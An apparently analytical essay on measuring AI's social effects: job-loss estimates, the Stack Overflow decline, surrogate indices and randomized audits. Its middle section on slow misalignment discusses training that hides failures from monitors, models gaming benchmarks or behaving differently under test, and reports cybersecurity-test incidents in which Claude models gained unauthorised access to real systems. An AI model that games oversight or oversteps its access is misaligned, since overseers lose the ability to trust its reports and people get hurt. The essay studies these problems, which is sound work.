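AI seems to have cost young people 12,000 exposed jobs. But the same calculation for the two years before the release gives

(100 − 108) − (100 − 96) = −12.

The exposed occupations were already falling behind at the same rate before ChatGPT. If that trend would have continued without it, the true effect is zero. If the earlier fall was a temporary correction that would have ended in 2022, the true effect may be the full 12,000. The figures in the table are consistent with both possibilities.

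The ADP data have a milder version of this problem. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, as the pandemic shut down in-person work. That gain was gone by November 2022, and relative employment has fallen about 17 more points since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal should have stopped once employment was back at its old level. This is a good argument that the end of the pandemic boom doesn't explain the whole decline. But the relative decline averaged roughly 0.4 points a month both before and after ChatGPT's release, so its pace is not evidence that AI contributed.

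In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. He suspects remote work is a cause.

November 2022 may also be the wrong starting date. Few employers could have replaced a junior employee with the first version of ChatGPT. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that until December 2025, AI was not good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. The ADP gap had already reached 15% by July 2025, so if he is right, most of it opened before AI could have replaced those workers. But firms may also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, in which case AI could have started to affect jobs before it was able to do them.

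Researchers could compare outcomes before and after the first dose in a drug trial or the first day of the ChatGPT ban. AI's effect on hiring has no such start date, so they have to choose one, and a later date puts more of AI's possible effect in the "before" period.

### No economy without AI

Even if the exposed and comparison groups would have followed the same trend, the comparison group must also be unaffected by AI. Write τ₁ and τ₀ for AI's effects on employment growth in exposed and other occupations, and g₁ and g₀ for the growth each would have had without AI. Difference-in-differences then estimates

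(τ₁ − τ₀) + (g₁ − g₀).

The second bracket is the problem of different trends. The first equals the effect on exposed jobs only if τ₀ is zero.

Suppose each group of occupations employs 500 young people, and those numbers would have stayed the same without AI. AI leads employers in the exposed group to hire 50 fewer, and all 50 find work in the other group. The exposed group now has 450 workers and the other has 550. By the "kept pace" measure, exposed jobs are 18% below where they should be (1 − 450/550). AI actually reduced them by 10%, and unemployment did not rise.

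Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for changes in how often workers moved between occupations more and less exposed to AI and found none large enough to explain their result. That check would miss graduates who went straight into less exposed jobs because they could not get the ones they wanted.

Spillovers can also hide harm. If AI reduced young people's employment by 5% in every occupation, τ₁ and τ₀ would be equal and the estimate would be zero. Economists use the term "missing intercept" for the part of an effect that both groups share. The Danish comparison has the same problem. A workplace that does not encourage chatbots may still lose customers to one that does, or stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon.

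Humlum and Vestergaard respond that adopting firms can affect others only if they themselves change, and those in their study did not. They also calculated that, under reasonable assumptions about how labour markets work, the missing intercept must be small. Their response is persuasive about competition between firms but doesn't cover hiring freezes in anticipation of AI, which they acknowledge would bias their estimates towards zero. Their finding that 99.5% of non-adopters said chatbots had not affected their earnings is weaker support. People can misjudge how a tool has affected them, as the METR trial of programmers showed, and the survey left out people who had failed to get jobs in these occupations.

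A randomized trial would not automatically solve this. An investigator could give AI to half the firms in an industry, but if those firms took business from the other half, the difference between the two groups would include both the first group's gain and the second group's loss. To measure the total effect, the investigator would need whole labour markets without AI, which are now hard to find. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that empirical studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because AI arrived recently and firms still make modest use of it. Waiting will help with both problems, but it will also leave fewer firms and workers unaffected by AI for comparison.

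### Why Stack Overflow was easier

Researchers have attributed at least one large social change to ChatGPT with more confidence. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer each other's questions, had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, they fell from about 60,000 to 40,000, more than five times as fast.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared the site with four similar forums. One was its Russian-language version and another a Chinese forum for programmers, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in either country. The other two were for mathematics, which early ChatGPT did badly. Compared with these forums, posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15% on average over the six months, and by about 25% by the end.

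The forums had followed similar trends before the release, and the result held when the researchers allowed each forum its own long-term trend. Within Stack Overflow, posts fell more for widely used programming languages such as Python, for which ChatGPT had more training data, as expected if ChatGPT caused the decline. Some Russian and Chinese programmers got around the restrictions, so the comparison forums probably lost some posts to ChatGPT too, and the true effect may be larger than 25%. Questions alone fell by an estimated 10%, but that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

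The comparison worked because some programmers kept all or nearly all of their access to their old way of getting help but could not easily use ChatGPT. The effect could also appear quickly, because programmers could ask ChatGPT instead of Stack Overflow on the day ChatGPT came out, while an employer may take a year to decide that it needs fewer juniors. The change was large compared with the existing trend, and no other shock is known to have affected Stack Overflow that week but not the other four forums. Young people's jobs have changed more slowly, several shocks came together, and no group of employers was clearly cut off from AI.

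Even this finding does not apply to every website where people ask for help. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares Reddit communities where people seek information with other communities on the site. It finds no decline in help-seeking after ChatGPT's release and rules out one larger than 3.4%.

The comparison with Russian and Chinese forums was also usable only briefly. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ended it in May 2023 because models soon became available in both countries and improved at mathematics. Posts on Stack Overflow kept falling, to about 30,000 a week by May 2024, but researchers could no longer use the other forums to estimate how many posts there would have been without AI.

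Later researchers have had to compare parts of Stack Overflow with each other. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) finds that questions declined in all 30 programming languages it covers, usually faster in those that had more questions before generative AI. That supports the idea that people turn to AI for the languages it has learned most about. But the comparison cannot show how much of the decline common to all 30 languages is due to AI, because AI could have affected every one of them.

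## Slow misalignment: when the monitored system adapts

Researchers lost their comparison for Stack Overflow because AI spread to every group they could have used. They can also lose their measurements if an AI system changes in ways that make its failures harder to see. This is a particular concern with misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. One report may be enough to expose a misaligned system that does something dramatic. But a system might spend years giving advice that pleases people slightly more than it helps them, in millions of conversations that each look fine.

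Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, accepts that this works in most fields, and thinks humanity will probably survive advanced AI if it works there too. He therefore worries most about cases where nobody sees what goes wrong.

### Fewer error messages, more errors

Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some faults, but for others they remove the message, so the software fails silently. The dashboard improves while customers gradually get a worse product, because nobody repairs a fault that produces no message. This can happen even if the developers don't intend it, because managers who keep whatever changes lower the count will keep some that hide faults.

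He argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback does the same thing. In this common training method, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that get high ratings. Raters mark down only the mistakes they notice, so training removes those and can favour the mistakes they overlook. This can happen even in a weak model with no awareness of being rated.

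Suppose a model fails N times a day and people notice a share p of the failures. The monitor records

R = p × N.

If the model fails 1,000 times and people notice 60% of the failures, the monitor records 600. If its successor fails 1,500 times but people notice only 20%, the monitor records 300. Recorded failures fall by half even though actual failures rise by half. Doctors' under-reporting of side effects distorts drug data in a similar way, but here the training itself lowers the share of failures that people notice.

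Training can reduce the total number of failures even if it hides a larger share of them. If it cut the total from 1,000 to 500 and p from 60% to 40%, the drop in logged failures would overstate the improvement, but users would still be better off. Wentworth agrees that training on feedback probably fixes some problems in the short term. His argument holds only if the remaining hidden failures include serious ones and developers have no other way of finding them. A developer could estimate N without relying on p by having experts check a sample of answers much more thoroughly than the raters did, and never training on the results.

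### Higher scores, worse outcomes

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a broader version of the problem, in which a gap grows between what people can measure and what they want. Police can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. Through trial and error they will find both methods, and only the number of reports is easy to check. Christiano expects AI to widen this gap because it lets organisations try far more strategies, which helps most with goals they can measure quickly.

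For a while, people would notice when a measure had gone wrong and improve it. Christiano thinks this would become too hard as the systems grew more complex, and that people would gradually lose their influence over where society was going. Many would vaguely sense that something was wrong, but they would also be getting richer, and people might never all agree that things had gone badly.

A measure can be imperfect without causing any of this. Suppose a company tries 1,000 versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that users rate highest. Each version's rating is M = H + F, where H is how much it helps and F is how much it flatters, both measured from the average version. H and F vary independently, following normal distributions with variances σ²_H and σ²_F. If the true benefit to users is H − cF, where c is the harm done by a unit of flattery, then the expected benefit of a version with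 rating M is

M × (σ²_H − cσ²_F) / (σ²_H + σ²_F).

If the variances are equal and flattery is harmless (c = 0), half of the winner's higher rating reflects real help. The company overestimates the improvement, but users still gain. If flattery does as much harm as help does good (c = 1), users gain nothing from the search. Users end up worse off only when c is above 1, and trying more versions then increases the harm.

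Christiano's scenario therefore happens only if harmful ways of raising the score outweigh the helpful ones and people are too slow to replace the measure. The first condition is realistic in at least some settings. In the Turkish school trial, the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores but lowered test scores. This condition might also become more common as AI improves, if models run out of ways to be more helpful before they run out of ways to be more persuasive.

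Some researchers think they already see a mild form of this in current models. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) speculates that models try to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other goals. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns against relying on such models to develop their successors safely, because they would try to do well only where someone could check. The first essay is based partly on its author's experience using AI for unusual and difficult tasks, and he or she expects far fewer problems in ordinary programming. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. These are the impressions of experienced people, and none of them includes a rate that a monitor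 could track.

### Why drugs are easier to monitor

Merck disputed how many heart attacks rofecoxib caused, but the drug itself stayed the same whatever the count. An AI company can change its model after monitoring detects a fault, which is a great advantage if the change removes the fault. But if the company trains the model to score well on the monitor's own measure, a better score no longer shows that the fault is gone.

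This also undermines some of the corrections for bias that work for drugs. Researchers can estimate the bias in a health database by studying dozens of harmless drugs, because the same bias is likely to affect the next drug they study. If every round of training changes which failures people notice, an estimate of bias from one model may be badly wrong for the next.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, sees this problem in the alignment benchmarks that AI companies publish. She says it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour or just taught it to game the benchmark, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge it themselves.

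Controlled tests before release have a matching weakness, because a model may behave differently during a test. In a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had intended in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. The results fit both explanations, but only better training would make the models safer in ordinary use.

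### Motives that change after release

Even a perfect test describes a model only at the time of the test. Mallen (2026), in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, argues that a model could start out with largely benign motives and develop dangerous ones during use. An unusual task might lead one copy of the model to adopt an unintended goal, and other copies might pick it up from shared files or text on the internet. As a milder example, Mallen cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X as that trait spread through its posts.

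Testers could easily miss the start of such a process. If a task that triggers it comes up once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including one. A product that handles 10 million conversations a day would have about ten. This is a good reason to keep monitoring after release, though someone would still have to recognise what had happened in those ten conversations.

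Mallen thinks consistent, hostile misalignment of this kind is still quite unlikely because current models are too unreliable and poor at long-term planning. Mallen also finds it somewhat reasonable for a company to argue that its next model is safe because nothing like this happened with the last few, if those releases were representative of the next one. But each new model is more capable than those before it. This is a problem of external validity, like predicting the safety of Waymo's next software release from the miles driven by its old ones.

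### Noticing in time

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated the scenario with Christiano, argued that societies usually notice the harms of a technology and correct them. He asked why people could not keep working on alignment and replace bad systems with better ones. He also doubted that organisations succeed by pursuing whatever is easiest to measure, since a company that maximises this month's customer retention may lose its customers later. Christiano replied that long-term survival and profit are also fairly easy to measure, so competition does not protect goals that nobody can measure. He agreed that people could keep trying to fix the problem, but thought that change might become too fast for them to succeed.

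Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute that last point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people and institutions take decades to reorganise around a new technology, however quickly it improves, which leaves time to find and correct problems. Their argument is convincing for hospitals and power stations, where regulation slows adoption, but weaker for chatbots. ChatGPT gained about 300 million weekly users between April and October 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably distinguish using a tool from depending on it, but if regular conversation with a chatbot harms people, they can be exposed to that harm without reorganising anything.

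Leaded petrol offers support to both sides. Wentworth uses it as an example of a harm that no laboratory test would have revealed, because the test would have had to run for decades on a huge number of people. But countries eventually discovered the damage and banned the fuel, as Ngo would expect. Blood tests for lead also remained a good measure throughout, because nobody was redesigning petrol to improve the test results. With AI, people might have less time to discover and stop the harm, and their measure of it might become less reliable over that time.

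The most useful evidence would come from tracking two measures of the same fault over several generations of models, one that developers train on and one that they keep out of training. If both improve, trial and error is working. If only the first improves, Wentworth and Christiano are right about that fault. It would also help to know how companies discover serious problems, since finding them through their own routine checks is more reassuring than finding them by luck.

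Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some support to both sides. On 30 July, it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. By the end of August, it had announced a series of changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This was a quick correction, but Anthropic traced the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both problems in documents about earlier models but had not managed to fix them.

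Anthropic also missed a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set that should have been included. Staff came across that set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found an incident from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The logs had recorded this abrupt event in full, but it still took seven months to find. A harm with no single event to search for would probably take longer.

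### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of how dangerous its models were, covering the period up to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). One argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. Mallen considers this kind of argument weaker as capabilities grow. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

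In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

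The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed parts, but made no redactions. Other evidence suggests that monitoring and safeguards can fail for a long time. The Next Web reports that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for 133 million chats with contractors.

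If the models are safe mainly because of what they cannot do, a more capable model could be dangerous even if monitoring is as good as before. METR's measurements give limited warning of that change. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

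The misalignment review came out on 20 October, 14 weeks after the last day Anthropic's report covered and seven weeks after METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5.

### A budget for delay

The time between the start of a harm and its correction can be divided into four stages:

total delay = latency + accumulation + recognition + response.

Suppose a chatbot harms some of its users two years after they start using it, and the company replaces the model every three months. Three months is close to Anthropic's recent pace, since METR's evaluations of Mythos 5 and 5.1 were 12 weeks apart. The other durations below are fairly optimistic assumptions. Graham's rofecoxib study alone took nearly three years.

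| Stage | What happens | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | The first users develop the harm | 24 |
| Accumulation | Enough cases reach the records to produce a signal | 4 |
| Recognition | Researchers rule out other causes and persuade the company | 6 |
| Response | The company changes its training and releases a new model | 2 |
| Total | | 36 |

By the time the company responds, it has replaced the model 12 times. The first users harmed spent only three of their first 24 months with the original model and the rest with its successors, so researchers will struggle to tell which model was responsible. Withdrawing the original would achieve nothing, because the company replaced it almost three years earlier. The finding is useful only if the cause is something the current model shares with the old ones, such as training on users' approval.

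Many people will also have been harmed without knowing it yet. Suppose a million people start using the chatbot each month and 1% of them will develop the harm even if they stop. After 36 months, 36 million people have started, and 360,000 of them have been or will be harmed. Only those who started in the first 12 months have reached the two-year mark, so 120,000 cases have appeared and 240,000 are still to come.

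Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much more reassuring if adoption is slow. If the number of users doubles every year, the chatbot will have eight times as many users when the company responds as it had at launch. If the number doubles every ten years, it will have only 23% more.

Some real harms appear in less than two years, and a large user base can include enough of these early cases to detect. Suppose 500 (5%) of the 10,000 people harmed among the first month's users develop the harm within six months. Doctors would soon notice 500 extra cases of a rare illness, but 500 extra lonely people would go unnoticed among the users who would have been lonely anyway.

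A randomized trial would not avoid the latency, because its participants would also take two years to develop the harm. It would mainly shorten the recognition stage, since researchers would have less reason to argue about who had chosen to use the chatbot. The trial would need about 51,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in loneliness from 20% to 21%. Half of them would have to avoid chatbots for two years, during which the company would replace the model eight times.

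The only way to save most of the two years is to use a surrogate. If a change in users' behaviour after three months reliably predicted the later harm, the total delay would fall from 36 months to 15, during which the model would be replaced five times. But someone would first have to wait two years to check the prediction. The company would then have to keep the surrogate out of training, or later models might do better on the early measurement without causing less harm.

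## Building randomization into monitoring

Few people would agree to avoid chatbots for two years, but a company can learn about cause and effect without randomizing access to AI. For example, it can randomly choose which updates to test on live users, or which users get a reminder to take a break. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) gives advice on combining such methods with cheaper evidence. Its 21 authors are academics and data scientists at companies including Netflix, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

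### The evidence ladder

Chou and colleagues describe an "evidence ladder". The lowest rungs are offline evaluations and synthetic evidence, in which AI models stand in for users. Companies can use these to screen ideas, then test the promising ones in pilots and live experiments. The top rung is long-run holdout groups, in which some users keep an old version for months or years so the company can measure the cumulative effect of its changes. Not every decision requires evidence from the top rung.

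The authors marked how far they agreed on each claim. They broadly agreed that keeping records of experiments is valuable and that companies should validate evidence against its intended use. A model used to screen ideas only has to separate promising ones from hopeless ones, but a model used to decide releases has to estimate the size of the benefits and harms accurately. The authors disagreed about whether synthetic evidence can replace live experiments and whether AI products need new methods of evaluation. Simulation is most attractive when live tests are slow or risky, but its mistakes may also do the most harm in those cases.

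The ladder is weak on slow harms because few changes reach the top. A two-week experiment cannot show a harm that takes two years to appear, and it may not cover the way people will later use the product. In an example from Chou and colleagues, users mostly give a coding agent routine debugging during the experiment but later use it to move code between systems. Adjusting the results cannot recover the effect on a task that nobody tried during the experiment.

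### Auditing a random share of releases

Live experiments take time, so companies would like to skip them when an offline evaluation looks good enough. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out when that is safe, using a customer support chatbot as an example. The evaluation scores whether sample replies solve the customer's problem, but the company wants to know whether real customers get their problem solved without needing a human or coming back within seven days. Agreement between the scores and human raters is not enough to justify skipping the experiment. Higher scores must also have gone with more solved problems across many past changes of the same kind.

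With such a record, the company can release changes that score far above the current version, drop those that score far below it, and test the rest on live users. In Schultzberg's example, a change that raises the score by at least 2.94 percentage points has at most a 10% chance of failing to help customers. About 14% of changes meet that threshold and the company drops 6%, so 80% still need a live test.

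Once the company adopts this rule, it no longer measures real outcomes for the changes it releases untested. If developers find ways to raise the score without helping customers, the untested changes cause most of the harm, and the remaining live tests may look much as they did before. In Schultzberg's simulations of this problem, the company released about 19 of every 150 proposed changes untested, and the share of these that did harm rose from about 6% to 31%. Checking the remaining live tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. When the company also ran live tests on a random 40% of the changes it would have released untested, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations.

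The company has to select releases for these audits at random. If engineers picked the releases they had doubts about, the results would not represent the other releases.

As a simpler example, suppose a company releases 20 changes a month based on evaluations alone. Normally 5% of them are harmful, but a fault in the evaluation raises this to 30%. The company reviews its audits in batches of eight and raises the alarm if at least three changes in a batch were harmful. If the live experiments used for audits always give the right answer, each batch has a 0.6% chance of a false alarm before the fault and a 45% chance of detecting it afterwards. A higher audit rate fills the batches faster, so the company can detect the fault sooner.

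| Audit rate | Live experiments per month | Average months until the alarm | Harmful changes released by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 8.9 | 54 |
| 40% | 8 | 2.2 | 13 |
| 100% | 20 | 0.9 | 5 |

Raising the audit rate from 10% to 40% prevents about 40 harmful releases and requires six more experiments a month. Raising it from 40% to 100% prevents only eight more and requires another 12 experiments a month, and at that rate the evaluation no longer saves the company any experiments. Audits need not delay releases, because the company can release a change to most users and keep a small comparison group on the old version.

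Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. An AI model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the live experiments had measured clicks. Differences in clarity explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks, which is no surprise because a clear headline isn't necessarily a tempting one. Because the link was so weak, the rule would have correctly required a live test for every headline.

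An audit can detect only the harms that its live experiment measures. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, for example, did well in live A/B tests even though it flattered users. To find harms that develop slowly, a company would have to follow the audited groups for years or use early measurements to predict later outcomes.

### Predicting the late outcome

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way to make such predictions by combining a short trial with observational data. Suppose researchers want to know how a chatbot affects loneliness after two years, but can run a trial for only three months. They first take a survey that followed people for two years, and use it to predict later loneliness from what people reported at three months. The result might be:

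predicted risk of loneliness (%) = 24 − 2 × evenings with other people per week + 1 × nights of poor sleep per week.

This prediction is the surrogate index. The researchers then run their trial and apply the equation to both groups. If people without the chatbot average 3 evenings with others and 2 nights of poor sleep, their predicted risk is 24 − 6 + 2 = 20%. If people with the chatbot average 2.6 evenings and 2.2 nights, their predicted risk is 24 − 5.2 + 2.2 = 21%. The chatbot's estimated effect after two years is therefore a one percentage point increase in risk.

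Random assignment ensures a fair comparison of evenings and sleep. Estimating the chatbot's effect on later loneliness requires two more assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that the chatbot affects later loneliness only through these early measures. The second, comparability, is that the early measures predict later loneliness in the same way in the survey and in the trial. Researchers cannot test either assumption with these two datasets, because the trial did not measure later loneliness and the survey does not record who was assigned the chatbot.

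Surrogacy fails when a harm occurs without changing the early measures. Suppose the chatbot also makes people less willing to confide in their friends, and this raises their loneliness by three points after two years without changing how often they go out or how well they sleep. The true effect is then four points, but the index still gives one. If this were the chatbot's only effect, the early measures would be the same in both groups and the index would give zero.

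Confounding in the survey can also make the estimate too large, a problem that *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) addresses. If depression keeps people at home and also makes them lonelier later, the equation counts some of depression's effect as an effect of the missed evenings. If an evening with other people lowers the risk by one point instead of two, the estimate should be 0.6 points instead of one.

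Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one location, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three others. With six quarters of records on employment, earnings and welfare payments, their estimate came close to the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years. Early employment is an obvious sign of later employment, but researchers have no equally obvious early sign of the harm an AI companion might do.

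Technology companies have made similar checks over shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions based on the first 14 days of 200 Netflix experiments with the results after 63 days. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the predictions missed up to 35% of the changes that had a clear benefit after 63 days. Overall agreement can easily be high if most changes have no clear effect at either point.

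*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. The experts largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions, though there is little systematic public evidence on this. In one exception, Facebook randomly gave some users a feed with fewer of its usual safeguards against clickbait and other low-quality posts. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

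The experts preferred to learn from past experiments how early outcomes predict late ones, but few platforms have run enough long experiments. An early measure can also stop predicting the late outcome once a company starts aiming at that measure. For example, a company could raise activity on day seven by sending everyone a notification every seven days. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". Their evidence mostly concerns users' activity and companies' revenue, and nobody has shown that early measures predict slow harm to users any better.

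### Randomizing an invitation

Sometimes people are unwilling to join a control group, as METR found when programmers would not work without AI. Researchers can still randomize something that changes how much people use AI, such as an invitation, a free licence or a reminder to stop. This is called an encouragement design, and participants can ignore the encouragement.

Comparing the two groups gives the effect of the encouragement. To estimate the effect of use, researchers divide the difference in the outcome by the difference in use:

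effect of use = (Y₁ − Y₀) / (D₁ − D₀).

Y₁ and Y₀ are the average outcomes with and without the encouragement, and D₁ and D₀ are the shares of people who use AI. D can also be the share who use it heavily. Suppose a chatbot sends a random half of its users reminders to take a break. In that half, 35% use it heavily and 20.8% are lonely a year later, compared with 40% and 21% in the other half. The estimate is

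(20.8 − 21) / (35 − 40) = 0.04.

Heavy use therefore raises the risk of loneliness by four percentage points among people who cut down because of the reminders, whom economists call compliers. Nobody had to give up the chatbot to produce this estimate.

In a trial in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), investigators offered a health chatbot to randomly chosen patients, and 17.1% of them used it. Using the chatbot made diagnostic tests 16.1 percentage points more likely, about five times the effect of the offer. Researchers can estimate the effect of use by dividing the difference in outcomes between the two groups by the difference in their rates of use. This also helps when people in the control group use AI on their own, as an estimated 13% did in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026). The difference in use there was about 70 percentage points, so if a trial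 like that measured an improvement of 7 points, the effect of use would be 7/0.7 = 10 points.

The formula works only if the encouragement changes how much people use AI, does not push anyone in the opposite direction, and affects the outcome only through use. The last condition is the hardest to meet. *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026) lists ways it could fail when students are told to use AI before a lesson. For example, the reminders themselves might affect how students take part. In the loneliness example, a reminder might lead someone to phone a friend without using the chatbot any less. Dividing by 5% multiplies any error by 20, so if such calls account for 0.1 points of the fall in loneliness, two points of the estimated four-point effect are spurious.

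The definition of a user can cause the same problem. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a trial of licences for Microsoft's Copilot, and one analysis counts workers as users only if they used it in at least half of the weeks. If the licence also changed the work of people who used Copilot less often, the formula attributes that change to the regular users and overstates the effect on them.

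Weak encouragement also requires very large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 21% to 20.8%, researchers would need about 1.3 million people. If they could assign people directly to heavy or light use, and everyone complied, about 3,200 would be enough. A large AI company has enough users, but it would have to survey more than a million of them about loneliness.

Null results are therefore hard to interpret. In *Guidance Over Adoption* (2026), encouraging econometrics students in Chile to use an AI study assistant raised their reported use but not their midterm results. The assistant may not have helped, or the encouragement may have changed too few students' habits for a benefit to show.

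An encouragement design gives no estimate for people who ignore the encouragement, who may include those most dependent on the chatbot. It also cannot compare using AI with never using it if nobody stops completely. But decision-makers sometimes need to know the effect of the encouragement itself. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) points out that institutions can allow students to use AI but cannot force them to. Similarly, a company deciding whether to send reminders needs to know how much they reduce loneliness. A reduction of 0.2 percentage points would mean 200,000 fewer lonely people among 100 million users.

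### What randomization costs people

Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, so asking users to agree to each one would be impractical. The people who agreed might also differ from those who refused. One defence of experimenting without specific consent is that releasing a change to everyone also exposes people without asking, and the company learns less from it. This is a good argument for testing minor changes when the company has no reason to think either version is worse, but a poor one for giving people a version that it suspects will harm them.

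A company that suspects harm can randomize a remedy instead, such as a reminder to take a break, but then it withholds a possible benefit from the control group. If counsellors can help only 500 of 1,000 distressed users, a lottery is a fair way to choose them and leaves nobody worse off overall. But a company could usually give a software remedy to everyone at once. Withholding it is easier to justify when nobody knows whether it works. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a video app randomly selected users to receive videos reminding them to sleep, and those users used the app 14.75% more at night. Among those who saw a reminder because of the assignment, the estimated increase was 92.85%.

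Liu and colleagues recommend clear rules for stopping a trial early to protect participants. These rules work well for harms that appear quickly but offer little protection against a harm that takes two years to appear.

Audits that include changes the company would have rejected raise a similar problem, because some users get a version the company expects to be worse. Chou and colleagues would audit only rejected ideas that are otherwise suitable for testing on live users. For riskier changes, a company can run the old and new models on the same live requests and show users only the old model's replies. Because users never see the new model's replies, this comparison can't measure how those replies would affect them.

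Investigators can also randomize the information a decision-maker sees instead of the decision itself. Liu and colleagues describe a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether judges saw a defendant's risk score when deciding on bail. Seeing the score had a negligible effect on decisions overall. However, judges might have applied what they learned from the scores to cases where they didn't see one, which would have made the effect look smaller than it was.

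A spillover occurs when one participant's treatment affects another's outcome. Suppose people given a chatbot spend less time with friends who are in the control group. If loneliness rises by two points among users and by one point among their friends, the measured effect is only one point, which omits half the harm to users and all the harm to their friends.

Spillovers can also make a treatment look better in a small trial than it is at scale. Liu and colleagues give the example of a digital health programme that did well in a pilot but was ineffective in a larger trial, because its limited staff took longer to respond when there were more patients.

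Investigators can reduce spillovers by assigning whole schools or towns, so that most friends are in the same group. But pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other, so 100 schools with 500 pupils each provide much less information than 50,000 people assigned separately. Detecting the same harm would therefore take many more participants.
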